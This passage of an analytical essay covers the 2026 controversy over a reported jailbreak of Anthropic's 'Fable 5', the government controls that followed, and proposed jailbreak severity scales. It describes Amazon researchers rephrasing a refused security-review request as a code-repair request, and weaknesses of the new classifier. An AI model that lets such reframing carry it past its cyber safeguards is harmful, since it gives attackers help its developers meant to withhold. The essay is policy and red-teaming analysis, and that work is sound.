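A second report came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised their findings with White House officials and then with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

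The next afternoon the government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had privately shown the paper, gives the fullest outside account of the research in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when they asked for that instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

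Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and denies that it was a bypass. But she also told the Washington Examiner that the researchers were trying to get past Fable's guardrails (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*). If a guardrail blocks a request in one form but allows much the same help in another, someone has bypassed it, whatever their purpose. Whether the bypass made anyone more dangerous is a separate question.

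According to Lawfare, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, quotes an official who called the controls "a last resort". According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reasoned that foreign adversaries could do whatever American researchers had done.

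Other motives may have played a part. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to a worry that China may have gained access to Mythos, which would be a failure of access control, not a jailbreak of Fable. The Decoder cites a source who thought the government escalated more because of its poor relations with Anthropic than because of the security risk. Anthropic says the order gave no details of the concern and that officials offered only verbal evidence. None of these accounts includes the output Sacks was describing, so outsiders can't tell whether it was worse than what Moussouris saw.

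The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that the technique gave attackers nothing new. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them on the same code. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail Anthropic had left out of its statement of 12 June. Every model that Anthropic tested could also write such code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

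Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models, including open ones, could reproduce the reported results. Their opinion is useful evidence of what such models can do in general, but Moussouris, who signed the letter, notes that the other signatories had not read the paper. Anthropic chose to show it to her, but nothing suggests that this shaped her view, and she also criticised the company's later fix.

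If Anthropic's comparison is right, the outputs in the report added little or no risk. But the comparison doesn't rule out worse outputs from the same technique, because the researchers had tried it on flaws that weaker models can also find. To settle the question, testers would need to try the technique on code with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't, and see whether it makes Fable 5 find them. Anthropic's post reports no such test.

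Commentators outside Anthropic disagreed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that people had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. Thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concluded that there had been no jailbreak, but still thought Anthropic should have taken the model down. Thezvi's two views are compatible, because a company can have reasons to withdraw a model while it investigates a report that turns out to be minor.

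The evidence since June has mostly supported Anthropic's narrower claim. No universal jailbreak was known when the model returned, and FAR.AI found none in July, although Franco's attack showed that some harmful answers still get through. This evidence is about a version that is no longer current. By December, Gray Swan's testers were using Fable 5.2 for a new public tracker of AI risks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

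In June, people should have stopped believing that Fable 5 would never help an unvetted user find a software flaw, but they had little reason to doubt that a universal jailbreak was hard to find. Anthropic had predicted narrow jailbreaks, and far more people look for them after a public launch than during a bounty. If 10,000 people each spent an hour attacking the model in its first three days, they would have put in up to ten times the 1,000 hours that Anthropic reported for the bounty.

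### What the new classifier shows

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information that Anthropic considers too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also says the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

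The 99% figure shows that the repair worked against a known attack. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts it tried, how much they differed, or whether anyone who knew about the new classifier tried to get round it. Anthropic trained the classifier to block the behaviour and not just the prompts, so it may well stop other wordings of the same request. But the figure is almost no evidence that the classifier would stop a technique that disguises a different request or hides the output from it.

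FAR.AI's later test fills only part of this gap, because FAR.AI looked only for universal jailbreaks. A technique like Amazon's, which got the model to do one kind of task, would not appear in the results.

Anthropic says the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no rate. The earlier figure of under 5% of sessions can't serve as a baseline, because it includes requests that the classifiers were right to block. Moussouris had predicted before the fix that more harmless requests would be flagged. A defender trying to repair a program and an attacker looking for its weaknesses may send identical requests, so a stricter filter catches both. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that most organisations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos 5.

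When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. The repair therefore does little to stop an attacker who wants what Amazon's researchers got. Its benefits outweigh its drawbacks mainly if the technique could also have made Fable 5 do something that Opus 4.8 can't, and the published tests leave that possibility open.

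### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic explained its view of the case in terms of a safety margin. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past them doesn't reach anything dangerous. The bookshop could do this by blocking all talk of a novel's last three chapters, although only the last one contains the ending. A customer who got a reply about the third-last chapter would have got past the filter without learning the ending. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

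Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only into this margin or slightly beyond, into ambiguous requests. It calls a jailbreak narrow and harmful if it unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a wide range of them. Anthropic rated every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

This classification matters because Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. That is probably correct, and it fits the record of other guardrails. But a developer that expects jailbreaks can't treat every new one as refuting its robustness claims, so confidence in those claims depends on who decides which jailbreaks are minor.

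In July Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. The list classes exploit development as "high-risk dual use", which Anthropic aims to block for now. It classes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find as "low-risk dual use", a category in which Anthropic allows many requests. The flaws in Amazon's report were minor by that standard, but the code that exploited one of them is harder to dismiss. Anthropic could reply that the code was a test script for a known flaw. If Anthropic had published the list before the launch, readers could have judged the report against it from the start.

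### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In the same post, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times more serious than the one below. The rating comes from adding up scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain.** How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have? Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out what works.
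- **Breadth.** On how many targets or kinds of attack does the same technique work? A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization.** How much effort and skill with language models does it take to turn a known technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability.** How easily can an attacker get the technique? A public one gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets zero.

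If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total score determines the minimum rating. Anthropic can raise the rating above that minimum, for instance if the jailbreak can't be fixed soon or becomes worse when combined with another.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have rated as serious. A jailbreak used to find Log4Shell today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

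On Anthropic's evidence, the technique in Amazon's report would also score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. This axis is a problem because the score depends on what the reporter chose to demonstrate. A responsible researcher who tests a jailbreak on old or planted flaws, to avoid creating a new weapon, will nearly always show a low gain. Before assigning a zero, the developer should privately try the technique on harder tasks.

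### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework is meant to give developers a common way to measure attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

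The framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company contributed to the text. The framework combines four scores from 0 to 3, two for severity and two for likelihood, into a rating from low to critical.

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or models do as well | The attacker gets about what the model could do without guardrails |
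| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Highly skilled people must steer it | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain again matters most, and it limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the final rating. A zero means that the developer should deal with the jailbreak through ordinary policies and security ratings, and the Forum stresses that the jailbreak may still be harmful.

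Neither scale measures how much a jailbreak reveals about guardrails in general. The scale in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a security vendor, comes closer. It scores a technique by the share of vendors affected ($B_V$), the share of models affected ($B_M$), the share of subjects it can target ($R_T$) and the quality of the output ($F_D$):

$$\text{score}=10\,(0.25\,B_V+0.15\,B_M+0.3\,R_T+0.3\,F_D)$$

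0DIN gives the example of a technique that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and produces output of 80% quality. It scores 6.95 out of 10, but could be rated CJS-0 if its output were available elsewhere. A developer deciding which repair is most urgent needs to know the capability gain. 0DIN's measure is more useful to a tester checking whether a whole method of defence is failing.

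### Developers rating their own failures

Anthropic drafted its severity scale in the month after the government shut down its model over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered trivial. The scale would have supported Anthropic's position. The Forum's members are also developers, and they benefit if most jailbreaks are rated as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers already dispute the severity of the jailbreaks FAR.AI reports to them, and that developers set their own deadlines for fixing them.

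Anthropic's rule that nobody can lower a rating below its floor helps less than it seems, because the developer can still choose low scores for the axes. A zero for capability gain is especially convenient because it makes the other three axes irrelevant.

Developers can reasonably argue that they are well placed to judge a reported break. They can see the logs, run the model without its guardrails and test a dangerous technique without spreading it, and most outsiders can't. Outsiders also have interests of their own. Amazon sells AI services and has invested in Anthropic, and a researcher who finds a jailbreak gets more attention if it sounds alarming. With a shared scale, both sides at least have to say which axis they disagree about. If officials had scored Amazon's technique 3 for capability gain and Anthropic had scored it 0, the two sides could have looked for a test to settle that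 point instead of arguing over the word "jailbreak".

A buyer should treat a developer's severity rating as a claim that needs evidence. The developer should publish the score on each axis, the tools it used for comparison and the number of attempts. The person who reported the jailbreak should be able to publish a competing score, and in high-stakes cases a body that neither side pays should repeat the comparison. Anthropic has promised to share significant jailbreaks and its fixes with the government for independent testing. This could provide such a check if the government publishes its findings.

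### Ratings that fall as other models improve

Both scales compare a jailbreak with an attacker's other options, so its rating can fall even if nobody fixes it. This makes sense because blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere protects almost nobody, and filters that block it also interrupt defenders' work. Under a fixed standard, many of the jailbreaks rated as serious would soon no longer matter.

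Rating a jailbreak by how much it adds to freely available tools can hide a growing danger, because those tools improve. Suppose a jailbroken model can find 60 of 100 difficult software flaws and the best free tool finds 40, so the jailbreak adds 20. A year later, the best free tool and the newest jailbroken model both find 70. The jailbreak now adds nothing and gets the lowest rating, even though any attacker can find 30 more flaws with free tools than a year earlier.

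A jailbreak's severity rating also falls when a rival's guardrails are weak. Each developer's rating may therefore be accurate even if none reflects the harm that all the models make possible together. If the rival fixes its guardrails, the jailbreak immediately becomes more useful to attackers, and the developer may have left it unfixed because of its low rating.

The developer should therefore date each severity rating and list the tools it assumes attackers have, so that it knows when to rate the break again. It should also report a second figure that doesn't depend on rivals, such as the 60 or 70 flaws in the example. The bookshop can rate the leak of *Pride and Prejudice* as harmless because encyclopedias already give the ending, but it should still record that its assistant revealed an ending.
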